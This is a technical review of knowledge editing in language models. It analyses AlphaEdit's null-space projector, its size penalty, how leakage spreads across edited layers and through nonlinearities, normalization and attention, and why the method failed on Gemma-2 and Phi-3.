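They describe the default projector as almost identical to the identity matrix, which would leave every update unchanged. The projector removes only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions, so its diagonal entries are close to one and its other entries are negligible. They then compared results with and without it at many strengths of the size penalty. Over most of that range, the curves for efficacy, specificity and generalization (the share of edits that still work when the prompt is reworded) nearly coincided.

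Changing β, the weight on the size penalty ‖ΔP‖², had a much larger effect. AlphaEdit's published formula sets β to 1. With the projector on, the model collapsed at β = 0.00001 but scored well on all three measures at β = 10. At β = 0.00001 the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during editing, and at 0.0001 they had large spikes. They stayed bounded from 0.001 upwards.

AlphaEdit's formula explains why a small β is dangerous. For a single new key k1 with no earlier edits, let r be the gap between the wanted output and the current one. The update is then

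ΔP = r(Pk1)ᵀ/(β + ‖Pk1‖²)

The update's norm is ‖r‖ × ‖Pk1‖/(β + ‖Pk1‖²). Its maximum is ‖r‖/(2√β), reached when ‖Pk1‖² = β. The update can therefore be at most half as large as r, the gap it has to close, when β = 1, but up to 158 times as large when β = 0.00001. Because the leakage bound grows with the square of this norm, a small β, which penalizes update size only weakly, can easily undo the benefit of a low cutoff.

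Once β is large enough to prevent collapse, though, its exact value matters much less. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results, in percent, for LLaMA-3 after about 1,000 CounterFact edits. The last row comes from a control run for their own editing method in which they weighted all parameters equally, which leaves AlphaEdit's objective without the projector.

| Projector | β | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
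|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
| On | 0.1 | 99.79 | 91.44 | 74.17 |
| On | 0.01 | 99.79 | 91.18 | 74.56 |
| On | 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |
| Off | 0.001 | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |

With the projector on, weakening the penalty a thousandfold raised specificity by only 1.7 points. The average of the three scores changed by 0.8 points on LLaMA-3 and 0.4 on Olmo-3. On Qwen2.5 it changed by 1.6, mostly because specificity fell from 66.2% to 62.6% at the weakest setting. Yang and colleagues give 0.81 points as the largest change, which is correct only for LLaMA-3. The size penalty therefore mainly needs to be above a safe minimum, and its exact strength beyond that has little effect.

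The last two rows also suggest that the projector improves specificity, which at β = 0.001 was 2.7 points higher with the projector than without it. These are single runs from separate experiments, but when Yang and colleagues repeated AlphaEdit with three random orders of edits, the standard deviation of its specificity was only 0.3 points. The gap is therefore probably real, and it fits poorly with their conclusion that the projector contributes little.

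A projector can look like the identity matrix and still matter, because the few directions it removes are the ones with the largest eigenvalues. The stored inputs have their largest components in those directions, so weight changes there alter the outputs for those inputs the most. New keys may well have large components there too, since the same layers produce them. The number of removed directions is therefore a poor measure of protection. The proportion R, or the leakage with and without the projector, would be more informative.

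Fang and colleagues added the projector to three other editors, MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, and report average improvements of 28% in editing performance and 43% in general ability. These results show that projection can help methods that control the size of their updates differently from AlphaEdit, but not what the projector adds to AlphaEdit itself, which already has a size penalty. The comparison by Yang and colleagues is a better test of that because it changes only the projector.

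The size penalty may also explain part of AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT. MEMIT's penalty along a direction is λ times the averaged eigenvalue, and Fang and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for LLaMA-3. At AlphaEdit's cutoff, an eigenvalue of 0.01, MEMIT's penalty is 150 and AlphaEdit's is 1, so just below the cutoff AlphaEdit protects the stored inputs less than MEMIT does. But for eigenvalues below about 0.00007, MEMIT's penalty is smaller than AlphaEdit's, and it approaches zero along directions in which the stored inputs have almost no component. Updates there can become very large, much as they did in AlphaEdit when β was too small. This conjecture would explain why AlphaEdit is more stable without assuming that it protects K0 better.

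Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit's official code with 2,000 edits on the three original models and closely matched the published efficacy, generalization and specificity. On LLaMA-3, for example, they measured a specificity of 69.0%, against 67.9% in the original paper. They did not compare versions with and without the projector, so their results do not show why AlphaEdit scores well.

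Good AlphaEdit scores are thus weak evidence that the null-space guarantee is what preserves the model's behavior. Preparing the projector also took 10.8 of the 11.3 hours that Yang and colleagues needed for a complete AlphaEdit run.

### Protection and room to learn

Lowering the cutoff can strengthen a default projector that is too weak, but it also makes edits harder. When Yang and colleagues lowered it on LLaMA-3, specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. A lower cutoff protects more of the directions that stored inputs use, and adding new facts requires changes along those same directions.

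For a single new key, AlphaEdit achieves a share ‖Pk1‖²/(β + ‖Pk1‖²) of the intended change in a layer. If β = 1 and a stricter cutoff reduces ‖Pk1‖² from 9 to 1, the share falls from 90% to 50%. Lowering β would restore the share, but only by making the update larger.

A lower cutoff can raise the leakage bound. An update that closes the whole gap r must have norm at least ‖r‖/‖Pk1‖, and for the smallest such update the bound on squared leakage is τ‖r‖²/‖Pk1‖². If lowering the cutoff from 0.02 to 0.002 also reduces ‖Pk1‖² from 4 to 0.2, the bound doubles from 0.005‖r‖² to 0.01‖r‖². Lowering the cutoff reduces the bound only if ‖Pk1‖² shrinks by a smaller factor than the cutoff.

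Wang and colleagues measured the same trade-off in continual learning by varying a. In the table below, forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points, and accuracy is the average over all tasks at the end of training, in percent.

| a | Forgetting, 10 CIFAR-100 tasks | Accuracy | Forgetting, 25 TinyImageNet tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 73.77 | 6.05 | 58.28 |
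| 20 | 1.96 | 74.64 | 7.19 | 59.10 |
| 30 | 2.54 | 74.80 | 8.96 | 58.53 |
| 40 | 2.86 | 74.94 | 10.14 | 58.22 |
| 50 | 2.98 | 75.03 | 11.57 | 57.14 |

A looser cutoff always increased forgetting. Over ten tasks, it still raised average accuracy because the network's gains on new tasks outweighed what it forgot. Over 25 tasks, accuracy peaked at a = 20 and then declined. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for tuning the cutoff when the main goal is to preserve old behavior.

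Stricter protection doesn't always hurt learning. When Saha and colleagues raised ε on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, outputs on old inputs changed less, forgetting decreased and average accuracy improved. Every layer of their network still had free directions after the tenth task, and the method had protected 1,012 of the 2,048 directions in the largest layer.

In a smaller network, one layer ran out of free directions. Saha and colleagues trained the network on ten versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. That layer's weight matrix had 100 input directions, and they set ε to 0.99 for it. The first six tasks used 60, 22, 11, 4, 2 and 1 of these directions, for a total of 100. From the seventh task on, the projector for that matrix was zero, so its weights could not change. The network still reached an average accuracy of 93.9% over the ten tasks because its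 other two layers had free directions left. A network trained on all ten tasks together reached 96.7%.

How quickly the space for new tasks runs out depends on the threshold and on how similar the tasks are. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Saha and colleagues raised ε from 0.97 to 0.997 over the ten tasks. In the second convolutional layer, the method added 16 new directions for each of the sixth and seventh tasks, then 41, 56 and 45 for the last three. When the tasks were five quite different image collections and ε was 0.965, the method had already protected 78% of the available space after the fifth task.

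AlphaEdit never adds the keys of new edits to its projector, so it does not run out of directions in this way. However, this weakens its protection of earlier edits.

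## How updates in earlier layers shift the inputs of later layers

A cutoff keeps leakage small but seldom removes it. The remaining change in one layer's outputs shifts the inputs of the next layer, which then receives vectors slightly different from the ones its projector protects. If the next layer is also updated, the two changes can combine into an error that neither causes alone.

### Splitting the change in a layer's output

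Suppose that a layer with weights W received the input k before an update. After the update its weights are W + Δ and, because lower layers have changed too, its input is k + e. The layer's output has changed by

(W + Δ)(k + e) − Wk = Δk + (W + Δ)e

Here Δk is the weight change applied to the old input, and (W + Δ)e is the new weights applied to the input shift. The equation is exact for changes of any size. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, writes the same split in AlphaEdit's notation and notes that a null-space constraint controls only Δk.

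With a projector built from an exact null space, ΔPk is zero on every stored input, which leaves

(W + ΔP)e = We + ΔPe

The term We is the input shift e multiplied by the original weights, and it occurs even in unedited layers. The term ΔPe occurs only when a layer is itself updated and earlier layers have shifted its input. P removes any part of e that lies in the protected directions, so that part adds nothing to ΔPe. But e can also have a component in the directions that P keeps, where the update can be large.

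In AlphaEdit, the size of ΔPe depends on how far the shift points toward the new fact's key. For a single new key k1, with r the gap between the wanted and the current output and β the weight on the size penalty,

ΔPe = r × (Pk1)ᵀe/(β + ‖Pk1‖²)

With β = 1 and ‖Pk1‖ = 3, a shift of length 0.3 along Pk1 changes the protected output by 0.9/10 = 9% of r. A shift of the same length perpendicular to Pk1 does not change the output through this term.

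There is some reason to expect shifts that point toward the new key. AlphaEdit's update for one fact has rank one, so it moves every output it affects along the line of r. If the update changes layer 4's output on a protected prompt, that change is a scaled-down copy of the one it makes for the new fact, possibly with the opposite sign. The editor computes layer 5's update from the new fact's key as it stands after layer 4's edit, so this key already includes the effect of the full-sized change. How similar the effects of the two changes are at layer 5 depends on the nonlinear steps in between, which affect different tokens differently.

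### Two harmless updates that cause an error together

A small network isolates the term ΔPe. Its first layer is the identity matrix I followed by a ReLU, and its readout is (1, 0), so the network returns the first entry of the hidden vector. The only stored input, (1, 0), gives the hidden vector (1, 0) and the output 1.

Suppose the readout's update is (0, 5). Its product with the hidden vector (1, 0) is zero, so it satisfies the null-space condition exactly, and the new readout (1, 5) still returns 1. If instead only the first layer changes, and its update shifts the hidden vector to (1, 0.1), the original readout (1, 0) also returns 1 because it gives the second entry no weight.

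With both updates, the output is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. In terms of the split, Δk and We are both zero, so the whole error of 0.5 is ΔPe. Each update would have passed a separate test on the stored input that checked only the network's final output.

This error disappears if the first layer's update is exact too. For example, diag(0, 1), the matrix [0 0; 0 1], sends the stored input (1, 0) to zero. Both layers now meet their conditions, and the network returns 1 on (1, 0) with either update or both. The new input (1, 0.1) has no such protection:

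| Updates applied | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.1) | 1 |
| First layer only | (1, 0.2) | 1 |
| Readout only | (1, 0.1) | 1.5 |
| Both | (1, 0.2) | 2 |

The first layer's update seems harmless by itself, yet it doubles the error that the readout's update causes. Half of the total error is Δk, the readout's update acting on a hidden vector that nobody stored, and the other half is the new readout acting on the shift of 0.1. Exact projection in every layer thus protects the stored input completely, while a prompt very close to it can do worse with two edited layers than with one. (The hidden vectors here have no negative entries, so the ReLU leaves them as they are. The next section deals with inputs that cross zero.)

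Something similar happens in a real language model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 facts that no edit had touched. For each fact, Anand supplied a passage with a false answer and measured how strongly the model preferred that answer to the one it had given before editing. This preference varied a lot from fact to fact in the original model, but editing reduced its standard deviation to 0.62 times the original value. Anand interprets this as a loss of the ability to tell cases apart.

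Anand then reloaded the original model and applied the saved weight changes of the five edited layers in different combinations. Applying any one layer's change alone gave a ratio between 0.97 and 1.03, practically no effect. Applying any four of the five gave ratios between 0.79 and 0.85. The five separate effects add up to a reduction of about 0.03, but applying all five changes together reduced the ratio by 0.38.

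A layer-by-layer test would therefore have missed almost all of the damage. But the experiment does not prove that the damage came from updates acting on each other's shifts. Five changes that only add up would give a similar pattern if the measure responds more than proportionally to the total disturbance. MEMIT also has no projector, so the numbers don't apply to AlphaEdit.

### Created and carried change

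The split above covers one matrix. Wu extends it to whole transformer layers, with their attention, normalization and residual connection. Let H be the hidden states of all the tokens that enter layer l before any update, and let E_l be the amount by which they have changed afterwards. Write F for the function that the layer computed originally and F′ for the one it computes now. The change that leaves the layer is then

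E_(l+1) = S_l + C_l

S_l = F′(H) − F(H)

C_l = F′(H + E_l) − F′(H)

S_l is the change that the layer's own update makes to its output on the old inputs. C_l is the further change in the updated layer's output when updates in earlier layers shift its inputs. The F′(H) terms cancel when S_l and C_l are added, so the split is exact even though the layer is nonlinear.

A layer with frozen weights creates no change but can still carry one from an earlier layer. If no layer creates a change on some prompt, no layer has one to carry, which is Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues in different notation. But if one layer creates even a small change, it shifts the inputs of all the layers above it.

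An edit can change the outputs of later, unedited layers more than those of the edited layers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measures how much each part of an edited model contributes to its answer. In one model with MEMIT edits at layers 4 to 8, the feed-forward outputs of those layers contributed about as much as before the edit. The contributions of the attention outputs in layers 17 to 22 changed much more, although MEMIT had not changed the weights there. These measurements concern the edited facts, where the edit is meant to change the answer, but unintended changes to other prompts' outputs pass through the same layers.

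Running the updated layer on inputs saved before the update, and comparing the result with the old outputs, gives the change created by the layer's own update. Subtracting this from the total change in the layer's outputs gives the change carried in from earlier layers. Wu points out that the difference between the total changes at two neighboring layers is not the upper layer's own contribution, because the upper layer may also have enlarged, shrunk or partly cancelled the change it received.

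Some published leakage figures include only the change caused by a layer's own update. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) defines leakage as the size of (W + Δ)K0 − V0, where K0 and V0 are the original model's keys and outputs. This tests the edited matrix on the inputs it received before the edit. The lowest edited layer still receives those inputs, but in every edited layer above it, the same text produces different keys after the edit, so the real change in the layer's output may be larger or smaller than the reported leakage.

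### A bound on the accumulated change

Wu also derives an upper limit on the total change. Let g_l be the largest factor by which updated layer l can stretch a difference between its old and new inputs (its Lipschitz constant along the line between them). The carried change is then at most g_l times the incoming change, so

‖E_(l+1)‖ ≤ ‖S_l‖ + g_l‖E_l‖

The network's input has not changed, so E_1 is zero. Applying the inequality one layer at a time shows that the final change is at most the sum of the created changes, each multiplied by the stretching factors of the layers above it.

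For example, suppose that each of five edited layers adds a change of 0.01 and multiplies the change it receives from the layer below by 1.5. The bound on the total change is 0.01 after the first layer and 0.01 + 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.025 after the second. After the remaining three it is 0.048, 0.081 and 0.132, although the five added changes sum to only 0.05. The lowest layer contributes 0.01 × 1.5⁴, or about 0.051, to the final bound, and the highest contributes 0.01. Leakage of the same size is therefore potentially about five times as harmful in the lowest edited layer as in the highest.

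The bound is conservative, partly because it assumes that the created and carried changes always point in the same direction. If they were perpendicular at every layer, the squares of their sizes would add instead, and the total in the example would be 0.067 even with full stretching. If they pointed in opposite directions, they would partly cancel.

Measurements by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, suggest that changes from different layers rarely point the same way. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 8B and compared the change made at each edited layer with the change it caused at layer 8, the last one edited. The cosine between the two (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) was 0.72 for changes made at layer 7, 0.54 for layer 6, 0.41 for layer 5 and 0.34 for layer 4. A change made at layer 4 therefore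 reached layer 8 at an angle of about 70 degrees to its original direction. Like the attention outputs above, these results concern the edited facts and not the protected ones.

The bound also assumes that every layer stretches the change by the largest factor it can stretch any vector. In the two-layer network, the original readout (1, 0) has length 1, so the bound allows the leak of 0.1 to change the output by 0.1. The actual change is zero because the leak is perpendicular to this readout. Layers can also shrink a change. In one of Wu's training runs, the hidden states of a 48-layer model had moved by 139% of their original size at layer 36 but by only 100% at layer 48.

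These assumptions make the bound useless over many layers. If 20 frozen layers above the edited ones also had a factor of 1.5 each, the limit would rise from 0.13 to about 440. The bound is still useful for identifying which quantities to keep small, including g_l, which is easy to overlook. Because g_l is the factor of the layer after its update, an update that changes nothing on the stored inputs can still increase it. After the update (0, 5), the readout in the example has length √26, or about 5.1, so the bound for the leak of 0.1 is 0.51, and the actual error is 0.5. The null-space condition does not limit this increase. Only a limit on the size of the update, such as AlphaEdit's size penalty, can do so.

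### What a multi-layer AlphaEdit run recomputes

AlphaEdit edits layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA-3 one after another, a procedure it inherits from MEMIT. Everything it uses comes from either the original model or the model as edited so far. *MetaKE* (2026) describes the steps for editors of this kind in an appendix.

Before the first edit, the editor builds a projector for each of the five layers from the keys that the unedited model produces at that layer on the sampled text. Then, once per edit, it uses gradient descent to find a target for the new fact, which is a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer.

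The editor starts with layer 4. It computes the new fact's key there, measures the gap between the target and the current hidden state at layer 8, and assigns a fifth of this gap to layer 4. It then puts the key, this share, and layer 4's projector into AlphaEdit's formula and adds the resulting update to the weights.

Next, the method runs the new fact's prompt through the changed model, which gives a new key at layer 5 and a new gap at layer 8. The update to layer 5 is meant to close a quarter of this remaining gap. Layer 6 is then assigned a third of what remains, layer 7 half of what remains after that, and layer 8 the rest.

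| What the editor uses | Which model it comes from |
|---|---|
| Target hidden state at layer 8 | The model at the start of the current edit |
| New fact's key at each layer | The current model, with the lower layers already edited |
| Remaining gap at layer 8 | The current model, with the lower layers already edited |
| Projector for each layer | The original model, before any edits |
| Keys of earlier edits, Kp | The model at the time of each earlier edit |

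Three sources support the projector row. Liu, Liu and Li describe earlier null-space editors, including AlphaEdit, as building the projector from K0K0ᵀ alone. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines K0 and V0 as the keys and values of the initial weights. Fang and colleagues include a precomputed covariance matrix for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 8B with their code, which is possible only because the matrix does not depend on the edits.

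The editor corrects for input shift when it inserts the new fact, but not when it protects old ones. If the edit at layer 4 shifts the new fact's key at layer 5, the editor computes the layer 5 update from the shifted key. But the projector still protects the original keys of old prompts, so if the layer 4 edit shifts one of those keys by e, layer 5's output for that prompt changes by We + ΔPe.

AlphaEdit never changes anything below layer 4, so that layer's projector never goes out of date, but the projectors of layers 5 to 8 can go out of date from the first edit.

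*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports the same limit for its own method. For a single matrix with fixed keys, inserting facts one at a time with this method produces exactly the same weights as editing them all jointly. According to an appendix, guarantees of this kind fail when several layers change, because edits to earlier layers alter the keys and gaps of later ones.

### Unequal shares and the choice of layers

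Dividing the remaining gap evenly gives each layer a fifth of the total change only under idealized conditions. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) derives the equal shares by assuming that every layer achieves its assigned change in full and that the attention and feed-forward blocks in between don't respond to it. Neither assumption holds exactly, so a single pass through the layers often falls well short of the target.

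AlphaEdit's size penalty is one reason a layer may achieve less than the change assigned to it. Suppose each layer achieves half of its assigned change, and this change reaches layer 8 unaltered. Layer 4 is assigned 20% of the original gap and closes 10%. Layer 5 is then assigned a quarter of the remaining 90%, which is 22.5%. Layers 6, 7 and 8 are assigned 26%, 33% and 49%, and about a quarter of the gap is still open at the end. The highest layer's assignment is almost two and a half times the lowest layer's. By the bound, this is safer than giving the lowest layer the largest assignment, because leakage from the highest layer passes through the fewest other layers.

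Editing only one layer would remove the interaction between edited layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* points out that spreading an edit over several layers is a separate choice from the objective the editor minimizes, so a method like AlphaEdit could edit a single layer. It also gives this spreading as one reason for MEMIT's success with large batches of facts.

Whether spreading an edit across layers protects old outputs depends on how the changes combine. Suppose that editing one layer creates a leak of size s, and that five layers sharing the work equally create leaks of s/5 each. If the changes are perpendicular and later layers don't stretch them, the total is s/√5, or about 0.45s, less than half the leak from editing one layer. With a stretching factor of 1.5 per layer, the total is about 1.35s if the changes are perpendicular, and up to 2.6s if they all point in the same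 direction. An editor would have to measure both versions on the protected prompts to know which is better.

### What a fresh projector would change

Another option is to keep editing several layers but to recompute each projector after the layers below it have changed. The same output change, grouped differently, shows what this would achieve:

(W + Δ)(k + e) − Wk = Δ(k + e) + We

A projector built from the original keys makes Δk zero, whereas one built from the current keys makes Δ(k + e) zero, so the only change left in the output is We. In the first version of the two-layer example, the leak changed the hidden vector to (1, 0.1). Projecting the readout's update (0, 5) to be orthogonal to this vector gives about (−0.495, 4.950). The readout becomes (0.505, 4.950), and the output on the stored input is 0.505 + 0.495 = 1, the same as before the updates.

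The repair is complete only because We is zero in this network. If the original readout had been (1, 1), the leak alone would have raised the output from 1 to 1.1, and a fresh projector would have kept it there. The projector prevents the next update from changing the output further, but it cannot reverse the change that the shifted input has already caused through the old weights.

Computing new projectors for every edit would also be slow, because preparing them already takes up most of an AlphaEdit run, and each new set would require repeating most of that work.

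The same problem develops more slowly in continual learning. Wang and colleagues record inputs after each task, and these records would stay accurate if the null space were exact. If it is only approximate, each training step can shift the old tasks' inputs a little further from the recorded ones, which cannot be updated without the old data.

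## How nonlinearities, normalization and attention alter protected behaviour

The nonlinear parts of a network return the same output for the same input, so they cannot change a protected output by themselves. But when an earlier layer has shifted their inputs, they determine how the shift propagates. ReLU can block a small shift and let a slightly larger one through, normalization spreads a change in one coordinate to all the others, and attention carries a change in one token to other tokens.

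### Hidden units that switch on

Suppose a hidden unit, one entry of a hidden vector, receives −0.05 on every stored input. ReLU turns this into zero, so the unit's direction lies in the exact null space of the next layer's stored inputs. A later update can then give the unit a weight of any size, say 5, without changing any stored output.

Leakage in earlier layers can raise the unit's input. A shift of 0.04 brings it to −0.01, so the unit stays off and the output does not change. A shift of 0.15 brings it to 0.10, which turns the unit on and changes the output by 5 × 0.10 = 0.5, the same error as in the earlier two-layer example. In general, a shift of size s causes an error of 5 × max(0, s − 0.05).

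The damage comes from the large weight that the later update gave this unit. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, and here it reduced a rise of 0.15 in the unit's input to a rise of 0.10 in its output.

If a test with a small leak shows no change in the output at a shift of 0.04, a shift four times as large could therefore still be harmful. The derivative at the stored input doesn't reveal this risk either, because it is zero.

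Most current language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and these rarely return exactly zero. GPT-J uses GELU, which returns about −0.004 for an input of −3. If a unit stays near that value on all stored inputs, its average squared output is about 0.000016, far below AlphaEdit's cutoff of 0.01, so almost all of its direction counts as free. LLaMA-3 also multiplies each unit's output by a second linear function of the same input. If a shift raises both factors by 10%, their product, which is an entry of the key, rises by 21%.

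The choice of the next token also has a threshold, since a model that always picks the most probable token changes its answer only when another token overtakes that one. Wu gives the exact condition for a frozen output layer. Let m be the right token's lead over a competitor and a the difference between the two tokens' output weight vectors. A shift e in the final hidden state changes the lead to m + aᵀe, and the competitor overtakes when this is negative. If the lead is 2 and a has length 4, the shift must have a component of more than 0.5 in the direction opposite to a. The same leak can therefore change an answer with a narrow lead but not one with a wide lead.

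### Normalization spreads a change

RMSNorm, the simplest common form of normalization, divides every entry of a vector by the vector's root mean square, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, here set to 1. It turns (2, 2, 2, 2) into (1, 1, 1, 1). If an earlier layer raises the last input entry from 2 to 4, the root mean square rises to 2.65 and the output becomes (0.76, 0.76, 0.76, 1.51). The first three output entries fall by 24% even though their inputs did not change.

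The projected update doesn't react to this spreading, though the original weights do. The total change is the sum of two vectors:

−0.24 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + (0, 0, 0, 0.76)

The spread is a multiple of the stored input (1, 1, 1, 1). If the next matrix has received an update that sends (1, 1, 1, 1) to zero, that update also sends the spread to zero, and its output depends only on (0, 0, 0, 0.76). The spread therefore adds to the error that the old weights pass on, but not to the error from the new update.

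This separation holds less well in practice. Layer normalization, a common alternative, also subtracts the mean of the entries and can add a constant vector, and neither change necessarily lies along a stored input. When a method edits facts, the matrix W_in and a nonlinear function come between the normalization and the edited matrix, so rescaling the vector may not simply rescale the key.

Normalization also divides a small shift perpendicular to the vector by roughly the vector's root mean square. A shift of 0.05 becomes about 0.5 if the root mean square is 0.1, and about 0.005 if it is 10. Leakage of the same size can therefore be serious in a layer with small vectors and negligible in one with large vectors.

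### Attention brings in changes from other tokens

Attention computes a score for each token that the current token can draw on. The score is the dot product of a query, computed from the current token, and an attention key, computed from the token being scored. Attention then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials to get the weights for its mixture of the tokens' value vectors.

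If a protected token has an attention score of 2 for itself and 0 for one earlier token, and their values are 1 and 0, then its weight on itself is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and the output is also 0.88. An update elsewhere could change the earlier token's hidden state and raise its score from 0 to 1 while leaving its value at 0. The protected token's weight on itself, and therefore the output, would fall to e²/(e² + e) = 0.73, even though its own input, query and value have not changed.

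The earlier token's value may change as well, and the two effects reinforce each other:

| Change at the earlier token | Output at the protected token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Score rises from 0 to 1 | 0.73 |
| Value falls from 0 to −1 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.46 |

Made separately, the changes lower the output by 0.15 and 0.12, but together they lower it by 0.42, because the higher score gives more weight to the altered value. The null-space constraint therefore has to cover the earlier token too, which is possible only if the editor does not intend to change that token.

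### When the edited subject appears in the prompt

A fact edit is meant to change the hidden state of one token, the last token of its subject. Any prompt that mentions the subject then contains this changed state, and later tokens can attend to it. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured the consequences for 1,683 facts, edited one at a time.

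The edited model was asked about a neighboring subject, such as the location of the Louvre after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York. The question was then repeated with the sentence "Eiffel Tower is located in New York" in front of it. The model was also asked about other properties of the edited subject, such as the tower's color. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the true answer to the edited one.

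| Model | Editor | Neighbor alone | Neighbor after the edited sentence | Other property of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | None | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |

The false sentence also distracts the unedited models, but much less. On GPT-J, the score drops by one point on the ordinary specificity test (first column) and by 24 points when the edited subject comes before the same question.

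Two further experiments, with the ROME editor on GPT-J, suggest that attention is a main route for an edit's effects. Wang, Tang and colleagues copied the attention outputs of six neighboring layers from the edited model into the original one. This alone lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the complete edit. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model, the probability of the edited answer fell by 54% in one of two tests and by 90% in the other.

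ROME and MEMIT have no projector, but adding one would not remove the cause. Even if it kept the edited matrix's output on the Louvre's keys exactly the same, later layers would still attend to the altered Eiffel Tower token. Penalizing the extra attention while computing the edit's target helps somewhat. With MEMIT on LLaMA-3, it raised the score on neighbor prompts that follow the edited sentence from 30.6% to 45.6%.

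### Conditions that hold attention fixed

In continual learning, changes in the other tokens are easier to control because they don't need to affect old inputs. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out what this control requires in *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*. They froze the weights of a vision transformer, which treats each patch of an image as a token, and trained only prompts, a few extra vectors that each layer processes alongside the image tokens.

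The prompts play the same part as the earlier token in the example above. Training on a new task changes them, and an old image's output then changes only because its tokens attend to the prompts. Let each row of ΔT be the change in one prompt, let Q hold the queries of the old image tokens, and let W_k be the frozen matrix that produces attention keys. Let S hold the attention weights that the image tokens give to the prompts. The two conditions are

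QW_kᵀΔTᵀ = 0

SΔT = 0

The first condition keeps every score, and therefore every attention weight, the same. The second condition then makes the changes in the prompts' values cancel in each weighted average. Treating the two steps separately avoids a product of changed keys and changed values, which would make the problem quadratic. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since changes in attention weights and values could also offset each other.

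The first condition differs from the one for a linear layer, which would be XΔTᵀ = 0, where X holds the normalized image tokens. Apart from a bias, the queries are Q = XW_q, where W_q is the query matrix, so the condition becomes XW_qW_kᵀΔTᵀ = 0. For example, if the image token is (1, 0) and W_qW_kᵀ swaps the two coordinates, the prompt change (0, 1) satisfies the linear condition because it is perpendicular to the token, but it still raises the score by 1.

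Layer normalization causes a further difficulty. The transformer normalizes each prompt before computing its attention key and value, so the attention scores depend on the normalized prompt, while the conditions constrain the raw change ΔT. The normalized change is generally not proportional to ΔT, because normalization divides by a standard deviation that depends on the prompt. Lu and colleagues therefore also assume that each prompt keeps its old mean and standard deviation, so the normalized change is ΔT divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by the learned scale factors.

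The published versions of the two conditions omit these factors, which is exact only if the scale factors are equal across coordinates and the standard deviations are equal across prompts. For example, the change (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), but a scale factor of 2 on the second coordinate turns it into (1, −2), which is not perpendicular to (1, 1).

The method also deliberately relaxes the theory. It penalizes changes in the prompts' mean and standard deviation instead of forbidding them, and it uses approximate null spaces. It blends each projector with the identity matrix, at a weight of 3% to 6% in the main experiments, to let the network learn more. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the prompts does not give an exact solution.

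It still greatly reduced forgetting. The table shows the paper's results on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with forgetting in percentage points and accuracy in percent. The results for Prompt Gradient Projection, an earlier method that uses the linear rule, come from the paper's own implementation.

| Constraint on the prompts | Forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.33 | 87.27 |
| Prompt Gradient Projection | 11.98 | 87.76 |
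| First condition only | 6.91 | 90.58 |
| Both conditions and the penalty | 3.28 | 91.74 |

The linear rule barely reduced forgetting here, while the first attention condition alone reduced it by 44%. On ten tasks from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other kinds of images, the full method cut forgetting from 25.65 to 8.54 points.

A more recent paper from the same group, *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gives up the null space in order to train more of the model, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. It identifies shifts in attention as a primary source of forgetting. After each task, the method records which image regions the model attended to, and during the next task it sets the gradients from those regions to zero. This gives no exact guarantee, because all regions share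 the same matrices, so an update from one region still changes the scores in every other.

### Why AlphaEdit failed on Gemma-2 and Phi-3

Suresh and Hariharan blame the architecture for two failures of AlphaEdit in their reproducibility study. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to several newer models. Three of them show the range of results, in percent:

| Model | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
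|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12.8 | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

Editing worked on Qwen2.5 but not on the other two models. Gemma-2 also lost abilities that the edits should not have affected. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 12.4% to 0.5%.

**Gemma-2.** Part of this failure came from the test. Gemma-2's tokenizer puts a start-of-text marker in front of every answer, so the evaluation code read probabilities at the wrong position. The figures above are from after Suresh and Hariharan had corrected this. They trace the remaining failure to an extra normalization. Most models add the output of the feed-forward block directly to the hidden state, but Gemma-2 normalizes it first:

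h ← h + γ(W_out k)

They argue that AlphaEdit's constraint applies before this normalization and may not carry over to what comes after it. This argument fails for an exact null space, because the output of W_out on a stored key does not change and the extra normalization is another fixed function of the kind the layer-by-layer proof already allows.

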